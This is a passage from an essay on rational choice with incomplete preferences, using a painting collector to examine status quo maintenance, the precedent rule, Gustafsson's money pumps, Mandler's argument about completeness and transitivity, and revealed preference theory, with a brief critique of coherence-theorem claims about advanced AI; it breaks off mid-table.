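The gap in the collector's ranking only partly explains the loss. Someone who ranked z first, w second and x third, and who decided one swap at a time, would also refuse x and miss z. But she could avoid the loss by looking ahead, because she would foresee swapping x for z. Looking ahead doesn't help the collector as long as the rule applies at every step. The collector foresees refusing to swap x for z, because those two are also unranked, and so sees no reason to give up w.

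The claim can also fail when the offers are unconditional. Suppose the collector buys prints instead of originals, hangs one in each of two homes, and values a pair by adding the two prints' scores. The collector starts with x and w. The dealer offers z in exchange for x, and later a copy of x in exchange for w.

| Swaps accepted | Prints owned | Total for 3a + b | Total for a + 3b |
|---|---|---|---|
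| Neither | x and w | 38 | 26 |
| z for x only | z and w | 36 | 36 |
| x for w only | x and x | 44 | 20 |
| Both | z and x | 42 | 30 |

Each swap on its own lowers one total and raises the other, so a collector following the rule refuses both. Making both swaps would raise both totals. The collector ends up with x and w, even though z and x would be a better pair under either weighting.

Mandler's stronger claim therefore holds only if each offer covers everything the agent will end up with and is available whatever the agent did before. Real trading often violates this assumption, since people own many things and one purchase can make another possible. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, says more loosely that agents can protect themselves from harm by maintaining the status quo. That is true without any assumption about offers if harm means ending up with something worse than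 one had at the start.

### The precedent rule

In *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025), Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie split the theory of rational choice into two parts. One deals with what an agent prefers, and the other, which they call implementation theory, deals with how to act when preferences don't settle the matter. They compare status quo maintenance with an alternative, the precedent rule, under which the agent chooses arbitrarily between two unranked options the first time and from then on follows that choice and everything it implies.

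The collector who gives up z for x sets a precedent for x over z. Because the collector judges z better than w, the precedent also puts x over w, so the collector must refuse when the dealer offers w for x. The rule allows the first swap but blocks the second, which would have left the collector with something worse than z.

A collector could keep track of precedents with two numbers, the ends of the range of weightings still allowed. Let t be the share of the weight that goes to beauty. The two weightings correspond to t = 3/4 and t = 1/4, and if they agree about a pair of paintings, so does every weighting in between. Painting x scores 7t + (1 − t), or 1 + 6t, while z always scores 5 and w always scores 4. Taking x over z commits the collector to a t of at least 2/3, so the range shrinks from between 1/4 and 3/4 to between 2/3 and 3/4. Painting x scores at least 5 throughout the new range,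 so it beats w. Each arbitrary choice can narrow the range further. In the supplement to *Choices Without Preferences*, Sher and his colleagues suggest storing precedents in this form to save memory.

The precedent rule also avoids the loss with the two prints. Keeping x when offered z ranks x over z, and keeping w when offered x ranks w over x. Refusing both swaps would therefore rank w over z, which contradicts the collector's own judgement. So a collector who refuses the first swap must accept the second, and ends up with two copies of x, a pair that is not worse than any other in the table.

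The rule doesn't solve the problem of the dealer who will exchange z only for x. The collector starts with w and has no precedent for choosing between w and x, so may arbitrarily keep w and never get the chance to take z.

### How often the rules lose

Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie ran simulations to see how much these differences matter. In their supplement, a good is a pair of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of two attributes. An agent judges one good better than another only if it scores higher on both, like a collector who finds every weighting reasonable. Each agent owns two goods and has 50 chances to exchange one of them for a new good drawn at random. Two agents with the same preferences but different rules receive the same offers, and the program checks whether one finishes with a pair of goods that both would judge better than the other's.

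They compared three rules, with a million runs for each comparison. One was to choose at random whenever preferences didn't settle a trade, and the others were status quo maintenance and the precedent rule. With perfect memory, the results were as follows:

| Comparison | How often the first rule did better | How often the second rule did better |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo maintenance and random choice | often | 0.24% |
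| Precedent rule and random choice | often | never |
| Precedent rule and status quo maintenance | 0.34% | never |

In the remaining runs, the two agents finished with pairs, and neither agent could say which pair was better. The 0.34% presumably comes from opportunities like the one with the two prints, which Mandler described in 2005. The researchers suggest that random choice beat status quo maintenance only when it happened to make the choices that precedents would have required.

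These results support status quo maintenance as a practical rule, but the offers were random and didn't depend on what the agent owned. The simulations therefore leave out cases in which one swap makes another possible, and they don't show how the rules would perform against a dealer who picks the offers deliberately. Sher and his colleagues also urge care in comparing the percentages, because one rule may often beat a second, and the second may often beat a third, without the first ever beating the third.

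The small advantage of precedents also depends on remembering them. When the agent had a 1% chance of forgetting each precedent in each round, status quo maintenance sometimes beat the precedent rule. At 10%, the lead of status quo maintenance was much larger, and the precedent rule lost much of its advantage over random choice. An agent who has forgotten why it holds x may trade it for w after all, whereas status quo maintenance requires no memory of past trades. A mixture of the two rules, in which the agent refuses unranked swaps unless a precedent requires them, held up better when the agent forgot precedents.

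### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

So far the losses have come from particular rules. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson offers a pump meant to work against any otherwise rational agent with a gap between two options. It relies on the options staying unranked when one is made slightly worse, whereas a tie would break. He also assumes that if the gap survives a small loss to one option, it survives some small loss to the other. The collector's gaps meet both conditions, because a coin is too small a difference to close them.

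In the simplest money pump, the collector owns z and knows in advance what the dealer will offer. The dealer offers x for z, and then offers z back for x and a coin. A collector who accepts both offers ends up with z again and one coin fewer. Gustafsson concedes that this is a poor way to exploit anyone. The collector might stop after the first swap, leaving the dealer with z instead of x, which may neither benefit the dealer nor harm the collector.

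He uses the example to argue for a principle of precaution instead. It tells the agent not to take a path that could leave her worse off than the alternative and could not leave her better off. His argument goes step by step:

- Making both swaps is irrational, because the collector pays for a painting that was free.
- If a series of choices is irrational, then at least one choice in it is irrational, provided that nothing is wrong with the agent's beliefs and preferences.
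- The second choice is not irrational. Keeping z for free is no longer possible by then, and z less a coin is not worse than x.
- The first choice must therefore be the irrational one.
- Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent happens to do later, so giving up z for x is irrational even if the collector then stops.

This precaution protects the collector from the simple pump but leads straight into another. The collector again owns z and knows that the dealer will make up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the trading:

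1. Pay one coin to keep z.
2. Pay two coins to keep z.
3. Exchange z for x, free of charge.
4. Exchange z for x and pay one coin.

At the last offer, the collector could reasonably choose either z or x less a coin. At the third, x is free. Refusing it might lead to paying a coin for x and couldn't lead to anything better than x, so the collector takes x as a precaution. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between z less two coins and x, and the collector could reasonably choose either. Refusing the first offer might then lead to paying two coins for z, and couldn't lead to anything better than paying one coin for z. So the collector accepts the first offer and pays one coin, although refusing all four offers would have kept z for free.

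Wlodek Rabinowicz disputes the second step of the argument for precaution. His objection, applied to the collector, is that trading z for x is reasonable if beauty matters more, and trading x for z minus a coin is reasonable if historical interest matters more. No single reasonable ranking supports both trades, so the fault lies in combining them. Gustafsson replies that nobody makes a combination of choices all at once, so a rule against the combination can't guide an agent unless it specifies what to do at a particular moment.

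That answer has force, but it suggests that a rule could give guidance at the second swap. Gustafsson rules this out because he holds that a choice should depend only on the options still available. On his view, refusing to pay for z because it used to be free is like finishing a bad meal because one has paid for it. The comparison seems unfair, because people who give in to sunk costs choose something they judge worse. The collector judges neither x nor z minus a coin to be better than the other, so letting earlier options decide between them never requires choosing something worse.

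The four offers show the consequence of rejecting this. A collector who knowingly maintains the status quo expects to refuse every offer and keep z. Under Gustafsson's principle, that collector must still pay one coin at the start to avoid a two-coin payment that the collector is certain not to make. Gustafsson accepts this consequence because his derivation assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do. But it is less plausible than the claim that past options must never break a deadlock, so the money pump gives the collector little reason to rank the unranked options.

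### Choosing a whole plan

A collector who knows which offers are coming can avoid all of these losses by planning ahead. The collector lists the outcome of every possible series of swaps, crosses off each plan whose outcome is worse than another plan's, picks any plan that remains, and carries it out. When the dealer will exchange z only for x, the collector crosses off keeping w. With the two prints, the collector crosses off only the plan of refusing both swaps. With the four offers, the collector crosses off paying to keep z because it can be kept for free.

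The collector never has to refuse a better outcome to carry out the plan. When the collector chose the plan, no reachable outcome was better than the one it leads to, and any outcome still reachable later was already reachable then. The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences had to act against her own judgement to stick to a plan, but the collector uses the plan only to settle choices that the collector's judgements leave open.

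Under a shorter rule, the agent never takes anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This stops the collector from going from z to x to w, because w is worse than z. But the rule depends only on past options, so it would not lead a collector from w through x to z.

The possibility of planning bears on a claim that some writers on AI safety have made about advanced AI systems. They argue that such systems will act as if they were maximizing expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Their reason is that "coherence theorems" show that any other agent will follow dominated strategies. The theorems they usually cite don't show this:

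- John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and two further axioms. Their theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies.
- Dutch book theorems do show that some agents will accept bets that are sure to lose money, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief and not its preferences.
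- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes at the outset that preferences are complete and transitive.

An agent that puts a price on every possible swap will also provably lose money if it would pay to trade A for B, B for C, and C for A. But such an agent has already ranked every pair of options. None of these results gives an agent that has left some pairs unranked a reason to rank them.

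### Whether the agent would gain by filling its gaps

A better argument for completeness is that an agent with gaps in its preferences would choose to remove them. The collector's two weightings are like advisers who can each veto a swap. When the collector owns w and the dealer will exchange z only for x, the adviser who favours history vetoes swapping w for x, so the collector never reaches z. Both advisers prefer z to w, so they have a reason to agree in advance to allow both swaps. The collector would then act as if x ranked above w and z above x.

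The agreement can benefit both advisers even when they aren't sure that z will be on offer. Suppose the dealer will offer z with probability p, and the collector will otherwise be left with x. For the adviser who favours history, giving up w replaces a score of 16 with an average of 20p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 10p, which is an improvement if p is above 0.6. The adviser who favours beauty gains whatever p is, because that adviser scores both x and z higher than w. If p is lower, the advisers may still be able to settle some choices by lot, giving up x on some occasions in return for accepting it on others. This can make z more likely and w less likely without changing the chance of x.

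The first part of this argument shows that planning is valuable, but planning doesn't require a complete ranking. If p is above 0.6, both weightings favour the plan of taking x, then z if it comes up. The collector therefore judges the plan better than keeping w and follows it, while x remains unranked against both other paintings. If p is below 0.6, the weightings disagree about the plan, and the collector may keep w.

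Someone might object that keeping w is still a mistake, because the plan could never turn out worse. If the dealer offers z, the collector gets something better than w, and if not, the collector has x, which is unranked against w. But treating this as a reason to prefer the plan leads to a cycle. Suppose the colour of a ball decides which painting the collector receives:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
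|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | z | x | w |
| H₂ | w | z | x |
| H₃ | x | w | z |

On red, H₁ gives z and H₂ gives the worse painting, w. On white and blue, they give unranked paintings. By the objector's reasoning, the collector should prefer H₁ to H₂, and likewise H₂ to H₃ and H₃ to H₁. Yet all three gambles give the same paintings with the same chances. Ordinary dominance avoids this cycle because it doesn't apply when some colours give unranked paintings.

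The advisers' agreement matters more for an agent that can't look ahead but whose designer can. The designer might build in a complete ranking so that the agent takes the right first step without knowing why. This helps only if the designer expects some opportunities to be more common than others. Suppose the agent chooses between w and x in one of two equally likely situations. In the first, taking x leads to an offer of z, so taking w is a mistake. In the second, taking w leads to an offer of x⁺, a slightly better version of x, so taking x is a mistake. If the agent takes w with probability q, its chance of making a mistake is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 whatever q is. Ranking w and x changes only q, so it doesn't make a mistake less likely.

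Gaps are harder to manage when the results of separate choices add up. Suppose the collector is buying prints again, and x⁺ has a beauty rating of 7 and a historical rating of 1.2, so it scores 22.2 and 10.6. One shop offers x or z, and the collector takes x. A second shop offers x⁺ or z, and the collector takes z. Neither choice goes against the collector's judgement, and if the first print were lost before the second visit, the collector would have nothing to regret. But a collector who keeps both prints has totals of 42 and 30. Taking z first and x⁺ second would have given 42.2 and 30.6, which is higher on both.

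A collector who foresaw both visits could plan for them together. A collector who didn't foresee them could follow precedent, since having taken x over z implies taking x⁺ over z. Either way, the more purchases the collector keeps, the more avoiding loss pushes those choices towards a single weighting of beauty and history, even though the collector still judges neither x nor z the better painting.

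## Mandler's argument that the two defences cannot be combined

In the *Introduction*, Mandler describes how economists quickly deal with gaps like the collector's. They insist on a choice and treat whatever the agent picks as preferred, so by definition the collector's preferences have no gap.

Mandler objects that this changes the meaning of "preference" halfway through the defence of rationality. The money pump gave a reason to have transitive judgements, but it gives no reason to choose transitively when the judgements behind the choices have gaps. He first made the case in 2001 in *A difficult choice in preference theory*, a chapter in a book on practical reasoning. Its subtitle states his conclusion that "rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both".

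### The four premises

The argument has two premises about judged preferences and two about revealed preferences:

1. Judged preferences must be transitive, because a series of offers can lead an agent with intransitive judgements to a dominated outcome.
2. Judged preferences need not be complete, because an agent who can't rank two options can still avoid dominated outcomes.
3. Revealed preferences are complete, because an agent who has to choose between two options will take one of them.
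4. Revealed preferences need not be transitive, because an agent whose judgements have gaps can choose intransitively and still avoid dominated outcomes.

Neither meaning of "preference" therefore supports both axioms. The usual defence bases completeness on choice and transitivity on judgement, then attributes both properties to a single relation.

Mandler's standard throughout is outcome rationality, which requires only that an agent's sequence of choices never end in a dominated outcome. Bradley would weaken premise 1, since he thinks rationality requires only Suzumura consistency. This change does not help defend both axioms, because it weakens the case for transitivity without strengthening the case for completeness.

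### Choosing always and choosing sometimes

An agent's choice between two options may depend on which one it already owns, so a definition of revealed preference has to allow for choices that vary. *Non-transitivity with no irrationality* (2007), a blog post that works through the 2001 chapter, gives Mandler's definitions for forced choices:

- An agent strictly prefers x to y if it chooses x in every circumstance in which it must choose between them.
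- An agent weakly prefers x to y if it chooses x in at least some of those circumstances.

The notation x ≽ᴿ y means that x is weakly revealed preferred to y, while ≻ᴿ denotes strict revealed preference and ∼ᴿ a tie. The relation is complete because the agent always takes one of the two options. If it sometimes takes x and sometimes y, each is weakly revealed preferred to the other, so they are tied by definition.

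The post illustrates this with a woman who has inherited a scooter from her brother. She could sell it and buy a bicycle, but she keeps it. Later she moves to another city with the same amount to spend and buys a bicycle instead of a scooter. In both cities she thinks the bicycle is cleaner and the scooter more comfortable, but she has never decided how much comfort she would give up for cleaner air. Her choices reveal a tie between the two, though she has never judged them equally good.

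### What the collector's choices reveal

Now take the collector, who follows status quo maintenance and gives up a painting only for one that is better under both weightings. For each pair there are two circumstances to check:

| Pair | Choice when the collector owns the first | Choice when the collector owns the second | Revealed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| z and w | keeps z | swaps w for z | z ≻ᴿ w |
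| w and x | keeps w | keeps x | w ∼ᴿ x |
| x and z | keeps x | keeps z | x ∼ᴿ z |

These preferences are complete but not transitive. The collector weakly prefers w to x, and x to z. Transitivity would therefore require w ≽ᴿ z, so the collector would have to choose w over z in some circumstance, but never does.

None of these choices harmed the collector. The only swap, from w to z, was an improvement under both weightings, and every refusal left the collector with the same painting as before.

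A careless collector, who swaps unranked paintings on a whim, would reveal exactly the same preferences, always taking z over w and choosing sometimes one painting and sometimes the other from each of the other two pairs. But this collector can swap z for x and then x for w, ending up with a painting that z dominates. Since the two collectors have the same intransitive revealed preferences and only one of them loses, the intransitivity can't be the cause of the loss.

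### Why the ties look like a mistake

The collector's revealed preferences have the same form as those of the second coffee drinker, whom a dealer could exploit because she used small differences in price to break ties.

An economist who reads the collector's ties as indifference will expect the same thing to happen here. If x and z are equally good, the collector should give up z for x and a coin. If w and x are equally good, the collector should then give up x for w and another coin. The dealer could then charge more than two coins to return z, and start again. Mandler points out in the *Introduction* that this apparent intransitivity is why economists doubt that people will go on favouring the status quo. They expect people who lose money this way to learn to stop.

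But the collector turns down the first offer, because x and a coin are still not better than z. The dealer's scheme only works on someone willing to swap, as an indifferent person would be.

Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, uses the effects of trading to distinguish indifference from the inability to rank options. An agent can end up worse off by swapping options it can't rank, as the route from z through x to w shows, but never by swapping options it is indifferent between, however long the series of swaps. He adds that a single choice can't distinguish the two, because someone who takes x over z once could be indifferent between them or unable to rank them.

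### From an example to a general result

Behavioural economists usually explain the collector's behaviour differently, by letting preferences change with what a person owns, so that the owner of x and the owner of z count as different agents. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this makes many claims about preferences untestable and leaves no way to tell whether people's decisions have made them better or worse off. Incomplete judgements that never change can explain the same behaviour, and they supply a fixed standard for assessing it.

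A year later, Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, treated the argument formally. For agents like the collector, four assumptions are enough to prove the central claim:

- The agent's judgements are transitive and don't change.
- The agent follows status quo maintenance.
- Offers come one at a time in exchange for whatever the agent then owns. Each covers everything the agent will end up with, and none depends on earlier swaps.
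- For any two options, there are circumstances in which the agent owns the first and can have the second, and circumstances in which it owns the second and can have the first.

The proof first links revealed preferences to judgements. If the agent judges y better than x, it takes y whichever of the two it owns. If it doesn't judge y better, it keeps x whenever it owns x. So x ≽ᴿ y exactly when the agent does not judge y better than x. Since the agent can't judge each of two options better than the other, revealed preferences are complete.

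Suppose that x and y are unranked, and that a third option z is better than y but not better than x. Then y ≽ᴿ x, because x is not better than y, and x ≽ᴿ z, because z is not better than x. But y ≽ᴿ z is false, because z is better than y, so transitivity fails. It also fails if z is instead worse than y but not worse than x.

These are the only ways it can fail. Any violation must have the form p ≽ᴿ q and q ≽ᴿ r, with r judged better than p. If p were better than q, or equally good, then r would be better than q, which contradicts q ≽ᴿ r. If q were better than p, that would contradict p ≽ᴿ q. So p and q must be unranked, and r is better than p but not better than q.

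The agent still never ends up with an option worse than one it could have reached. This follows from the earlier argument about status quo maintenance, which needed the same assumption about offers. So an agent can be outcome rational and have complete but intransitive revealed preferences whenever a third option exposes a gap in its judgements in this way. If its judgements are complete, its revealed preferences match them and both axioms hold.

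If exactly the same options are better than x as are better than y, and exactly the same options are worse, no third option can reveal a gap between x and y. Mandler (2025), in *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, defines two such options as indifferent. Under that definition, every remaining gap produces an intransitivity.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about offers, because that assumption rules out linked swaps such as the dealer's offer to exchange z only for x.

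### One set of judgements or many

In chapter 4 of the 2025 book, Mandler defends his theory against the charge that incomplete preferences could explain anything. He argues that a single set of judgements explains all of an agent's choices over time, whereas behavioural economists risk making their theory unfalsifiable when they assume a separate preference at each decision.

Counting the possibilities for the three paintings makes the difference concrete. The collector may own any of them and receive an offer of either of the other two, so there are six possible offers. Each can meet with a yes or a no, which gives 64 patterns of behaviour:

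| Theory | Patterns it allows |
|---|---|
| A separate ranking for each painting owned | 64 |
| One transitive set of judgements, with status quo maintenance | 19 |
| One complete and transitive ranking, with ties left alone | 13 |

With separate rankings, nothing the collector does could count against the theory. Allowing gaps adds only six patterns of choice to the thirteen the standard theory permits. In each of the six, the agent accepts exactly one offer and refuses the other five. The collector fits one of these six patterns, swapping w for z and refusing everything else.

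The comparison is somewhat unfair to behavioural economists, who rarely let preferences change without restriction. A model in which losses count twice as much as gains, for example, rules out many patterns. But the count does show that admitting gaps doesn't make every behaviour fit.

### What forcing a choice achieves

Premise 3 looks like the safest of the four because a person who has to take one of two things will take one. This reasoning makes completeness true by definition, so completeness describes how an observer records choices and provides no guidance to the agent.

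Someone who flips a coin to settle every choice will take each painting on some occasions, so every pair is tied. This person's revealed preferences are complete, and they are also transitive because every option is as good as every other. Yet the coin-flipper may swap z for w and end up worse off under either weighting. The careful collector breaks an axiom but never makes such a swap. Under the forced-choice definitions, then, satisfying both axioms is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding dominated outcomes.

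Forcing a choice also works only for things that someone could offer the agent. It could not show whether Darcy prefers that Elizabeth accept him, or whether Marty, in another of Hausman's examples, prefers that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico.

How people are forced to choose can also matter. *Non-transitivity with no irrationality* suggests threatening people with an electric shock unless they choose. Someone who takes x under that threat has shown a preference for x over the shock, but may have no view about how x compares with z. Trades suit Mandler's purposes better than shocks because an owner who refuses an offer counts as choosing what they have, so no threat is needed.

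There is some evidence that forcing people to choose adds choices with little judgement behind them. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues found that people who were free not to choose were more consistent in the choices they did make. They suggest that such experiments can help separate hesitation from real irrationality.

Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, accept that completeness may be justified when a researcher decides to study choices rather than judgements, as some experimental psychologists do. They doubt that this restriction suits recommender systems or advice on how to decide, where it could produce behaviour that the user doesn't want. So whether premise 3 is useful depends on what the observer is trying to learn.

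None of this weakens Mandler's argument. He includes premise 3 because economists rely on it. If completeness holds only by stipulation, their joint justification for the two axioms is even weaker.

### Turning varied choices into a ranking

A more serious worry concerns premise 4. The collector's preferences appear intransitive only because the definitions count "sometimes x, sometimes z" as a tie, and an observer could treat varied choices differently.

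Cailloux and Destercke count a preference only if it stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context. They consider a change irrelevant if it does not alter the description of the options. Changing what the collector owns does not change a painting's beauty or historical interest, so only the preference for z over w counts. The other two pairs are unranked. The resulting relation is transitive but incomplete, and it matches the collector's judgements exactly.

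An observer could instead count how often the collector chooses each painting and rank the more frequent choice higher. Suppose the observer watches ten choices from each pair, and the collector starts with w in six of the choices between w and x, and with x in six of the choices between x and z. The majority then favours w over x, x over z, and z over w, which is a strict cycle. If the collector had the same judgements but had started with x six times in the first pair and with z six times in the second, the majority would rank z first, then x, then w.

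Scoring the paintings can guarantee both axioms. Each painting gains a point for every painting it always beats and loses a point for every painting that always beats it. Painting z scores 1, x scores 0 and w scores −1. Scores are numbers, so the resulting ranking is always complete and transitive.

But how this method ranks two paintings also depends on which other paintings are on the list, not only on how the collector chooses between the two. Suppose the list also includes two paintings with the same historical interest as x but slightly less beauty, rated 6.9 and 6.8. Both are unranked against z and w. The collector always chooses x over both, so x's score rises to 2 and it moves above z. Yet the collector still keeps whichever of x and z comes to hand first. To say that the new ranking reveals a preference for x over z, the observer would have to ignore every choice the collector has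 made between them.

The intransitivity depends on the rule for combining choices, but changing the rule doesn't restore the usual defence of the axioms. Recording only stable choices loses completeness, counting majorities doesn't guarantee transitivity, and the points system satisfies both axioms by ranking pairs on evidence about other pairs.

### Outcome rationality as the standard

Mandler admits in the *Introduction* that his programme depends on having described rationality correctly. His defence starts from a point on which rival theories of choice agree, that some decisions serve an agent's goals better than others. When people violate a supposed norm, economists should therefore ask whether those people would be better off complying. Anyone who tells the collector to choose transitively, for example, should be able to say what the collector would gain.

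Mandler also asks economists to test the axioms separately. A defence of transitivity should not assume completeness, because the harm attributed to intransitivity might then depend on completeness too. A defence of incompleteness should assume transitive judgements, because otherwise losses caused by cyclic judgements could be mistaken for losses caused by incompleteness. Premises 1 and 2 follow this method.

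A strict believer in revealed preference may object that outcome rationality isn't neutral because it relies on the agent's judgements, which the strict view excludes from the theory. But the forced-choice definitions remove this difficulty. Under status quo maintenance, the agent strictly reveals a preference for y over x exactly when it judges y better. An observer could therefore define dominated outcomes using choices alone and would still find that the collector avoids them.

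Bossert and Suzumura (2007) discuss a weaker standard, non-deteriorating choice, which requires only that the agent's choice be at least as good as some reference option, such as the status quo. A collector who kept w when offered z would meet this standard, because w is as good as itself, but would violate outcome rationality. The weaker standard seems too lenient, since the collector judges z to be better and could have it.

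*Rational choice* contains another standard based on outcomes. If a person's dispositions allow a series of decisions to end in an outcome, it must be one the person would have chosen directly from all the possible outcomes. Given a direct choice among w, x and z, the collector would take x or z but not w. Going from z through x to w is therefore irrational by this standard, as it is for Mandler.

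This standard does not imply the usual consistency conditions on menus. From {w, x}, the collector is willing to take either painting. From {w, x, z}, the collector is willing to take x but not w, because z is better than w. These choices violate the weak axiom even if the collector owns none of the paintings, so the conflict between gaps and the classical axioms doesn't arise only from status quo maintenance.

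But if outcome rationality is taken literally, people count as irrational for failing to foresee the future. Suppose someone has complete and transitive preferences, ranking z above w and w above x. They may sensibly refuse to give up w for x, not knowing that x was the only way to get z, and so end up with a dominated outcome. *Money-Pump Arguments* avoids this problem because Gustafsson's agents know in advance what decisions they face.

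Mandler's standard needs a similar restriction, and adding one has few drawbacks. A collector who knows what offers are coming can plan for any linked swaps, and can keep the current painting when there is only one offer. The collector's choices over single offers are still intransitive, but the collector avoids every foreseeable loss.

The standard is also useful for gambles. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) proposes a rule for agents with incomplete preferences over risky options and recommends it partly because it ensures outcome rationality. The standard must be stated with some care when there is risk, since an agent who loses a good bet has not chosen irrationally just because keeping the stake would have been better.

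### How far the conclusion reaches

Even with these repairs, premise 4 is only the claim that revealed preferences need not be transitive. Some agents will satisfy both axioms, with good reason. Mandler mentions a worker who wants the best-paid job. Wages are numbers, so the worker can rank every job, and the ranking is transitive. The argument gives this worker no reason to introduce gaps in the ranking.

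The collector could also come to satisfy both axioms for these three paintings, at no loss, by setting a precedent of choosing x over z and following it. But the opposite precedent would have been just as rational, so the collector's aims never required ranking x above z.

The argument also doesn't establish that gaps are the reason people keep what they have. Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defends some cases of status quo bias as fully rational on different grounds. On one view he discusses, it is rational to favour valuable things because they already exist. Someone with that attitude might refuse to replace z with x because they really prefer to keep z, and their refusal would look the same as the collector's.

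Mandler's main conclusion requires only that an agent with gaps in their preferences could choose as the collector does without harm. His further claim in the *Introduction*, that the classical theory was bound to fail as a prediction of behaviour, also requires that people often have such gaps and handle them by some rule that produces intransitive choices. People who always followed precedent would be much less of a problem for the classical theory.

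The premises "agents must choose" and "agents with cyclic judgements can lose" do not together imply that rational agents have complete and transitive preferences. Some other argument might still support both axioms at once. For instance, the collector who kept buying prints had a reason to settle on a single weighting, but that reason would not apply to a collector with room for only one painting.

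## Two replies for revealed preference theory

Mandler concludes that the collector's choices are intransitive by treating painting x as the same option whether the collector already owns it or would have to give up z to get it. A revealed preference theorist can object that keeping x and swapping z for x are different options, so the collector never chose inconsistently. The theorist can also accept the intransitivity but deny that it matters, on the grounds that preferences only summarize choices and don't need defending as rational.

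### Splitting the options

Whichever painting the collector owns, there are three options: to keep it, or to swap it for either of the others. With three paintings, that makes nine options. The collector's answers to the six possible offers fit this ranking:

| Position | Options |
|---|---|
| Top | swapping w for z |
| Middle | keeping w, keeping x, keeping z |
| Bottom | the other five swaps |

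The ranking is complete and transitive. The collector accepts the one swap that ranks above keeping a painting and refuses the five that rank below.

But a ranking like this would exist whatever the collector did. Each swap appears in only one of the six offers, so the answer to one offer doesn't constrain the answer to another. An economist can always put the accepted swaps at the top and the refused ones at the bottom, so all 64 possible patterns of behaviour satisfy the axioms, including one in which the collector gives up z for w and won't swap back.

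Splitting the options also weakens the case for completeness. Revealed preferences were complete because anyone who has to choose between two options will take one. But nobody can make the collector choose between keeping x and keeping z, since the collector owns only one painting at a time. The table ranks all 36 pairs of the nine options, but 27 of those rankings have no choice to support them because the two options start from different paintings and can never appear on the same menu.

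Cyclic preferences can be removed just as easily. Hausman imagines Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Suppose an economist counts taking x over y as one option and taking x over z as another. Jack then has a transitive ranking, with the first at the top and the second at the bottom. The coffee drinker who paid three coins to get her own cup back could use the same defence. She would rank one lump when the alternative is two first, then two lumps, then three, then one lump when the alternative is three. That ranking is transitive, but she would still have lost three coins.

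If economists may count an option as two different options whenever circumstances differ, no choices can violate the axioms. They need only add the date and the menu to each option's description. The weak axiom forbids reversals between two options that appear together on more than one menu, and under these descriptions no option appears on more than one menu.

### The last apple

Some splits are clearly reasonable, as in Amartya Sen's example of a guest at dinner. When the fruit basket holds one apple, she takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. When it holds two, she takes one. Her preference between taking an apple and taking nothing seems to reverse, which violates the weak axiom. But taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple and leaving another. If the descriptions of her options include this difference, her choices fit a single ranking: an apple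 with another left behind, then nothing, then the last apple.

Sen used such cases to argue that consistency can't be assessed from choices alone. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in the classical models, choices are consistent or inconsistent relative to an external standard, the preference ordering the agent is trying to satisfy. Revealed preference theory makes consistency a property of the choices themselves. Yet a guest who cared only about fruit could make the same two choices, and she would have gone without an apple for no reason. Whether to split the options depends on why the guest left the apple, which we can't learn from the choices alone.

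### Broome's restriction

In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, John Broome proposed limiting splitting by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, he says, there is a "rational requirement of indifference" between them. It is rational to care about manners, so taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of several. It doesn't seem rational to care whether one's cup of coffee was chosen over a cup with two lumps or a cup with three, so the coffee drinker's preferences still form a cycle.

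But someone then has to decide which concerns are rational, and completeness and transitivity don't settle that. Broome welcomed this result because he was arguing against moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. As Mamou reconstructs the argument, transitivity doesn't constrain preferences at all unless rationality imposes some further requirement on them. Mamou replies in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent. This assumption would stop a theorist from splitting options afterwards to rescue an axiom, but it doesn't help an observer who has only the choices and is trying to find out what is relevant to the agent.

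Broome's restriction also gives an odd result for the collector. Nebel argues that theories which base rationality on the agent's own attitudes can't plausibly imply that a bias towards the status quo is irrational. If so, it can be rational to prefer keeping x to acquiring it, and the restriction allows the split that makes the collector's choices transitive. But this collector has no such preference, because the collector cares about a painting's beauty and historical interest, which don't depend on who owns it. Broome's restriction depends on what an agent could rationally care about, so it lets an economist attribute to the collector a concern the collector lacks. A stricter rule would split options only where the agent does care about the difference, but to apply it, the economist would first need to know the agent's judgements.

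### Preferences that depend on what one owns

Behavioural economists usually split the agent instead of the options, by letting a person's preferences change with what they already own (their endowment). For single offers, the two approaches have the same effect. Mandler objected in the *Economic Journal* in 2004 that splitting the agent makes preferences hard to test and hides whether a decision has left the agent better off.

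Suppose a careless collector swaps z for x and then x for w. On the behavioural account, the collector preferred x to z while owning z, and w to x while owning x, so each trade satisfied the preference the collector had at the time. We can say that the two trades together harmed the collector only if the collector has a ranking that stays the same throughout, and unchanging judgements would supply one.

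Mandler thinks the lack of such a standard also makes prediction harder. People have a reason to drop a rule that harms them, so an economist who can't tell whether a rule is harmful can't tell how long it will last. He argues that if preferences are incomplete, status quo maintenance is consistent with self-interest, so there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

A behavioural economist can make such preferences testable by measuring the reference point, the position from which people count gains and losses. For example, an experimenter who hands out mugs at random knows who owns one before any trading starts. People's trades can then refute a theory that specifies exactly how ownership affects choice.

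Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, can be made this exact. Suppose an owner values a point of beauty and a point of historical interest equally, but counts every loss three times:

| Swap | Points gained | Points lost | Gain minus three times the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
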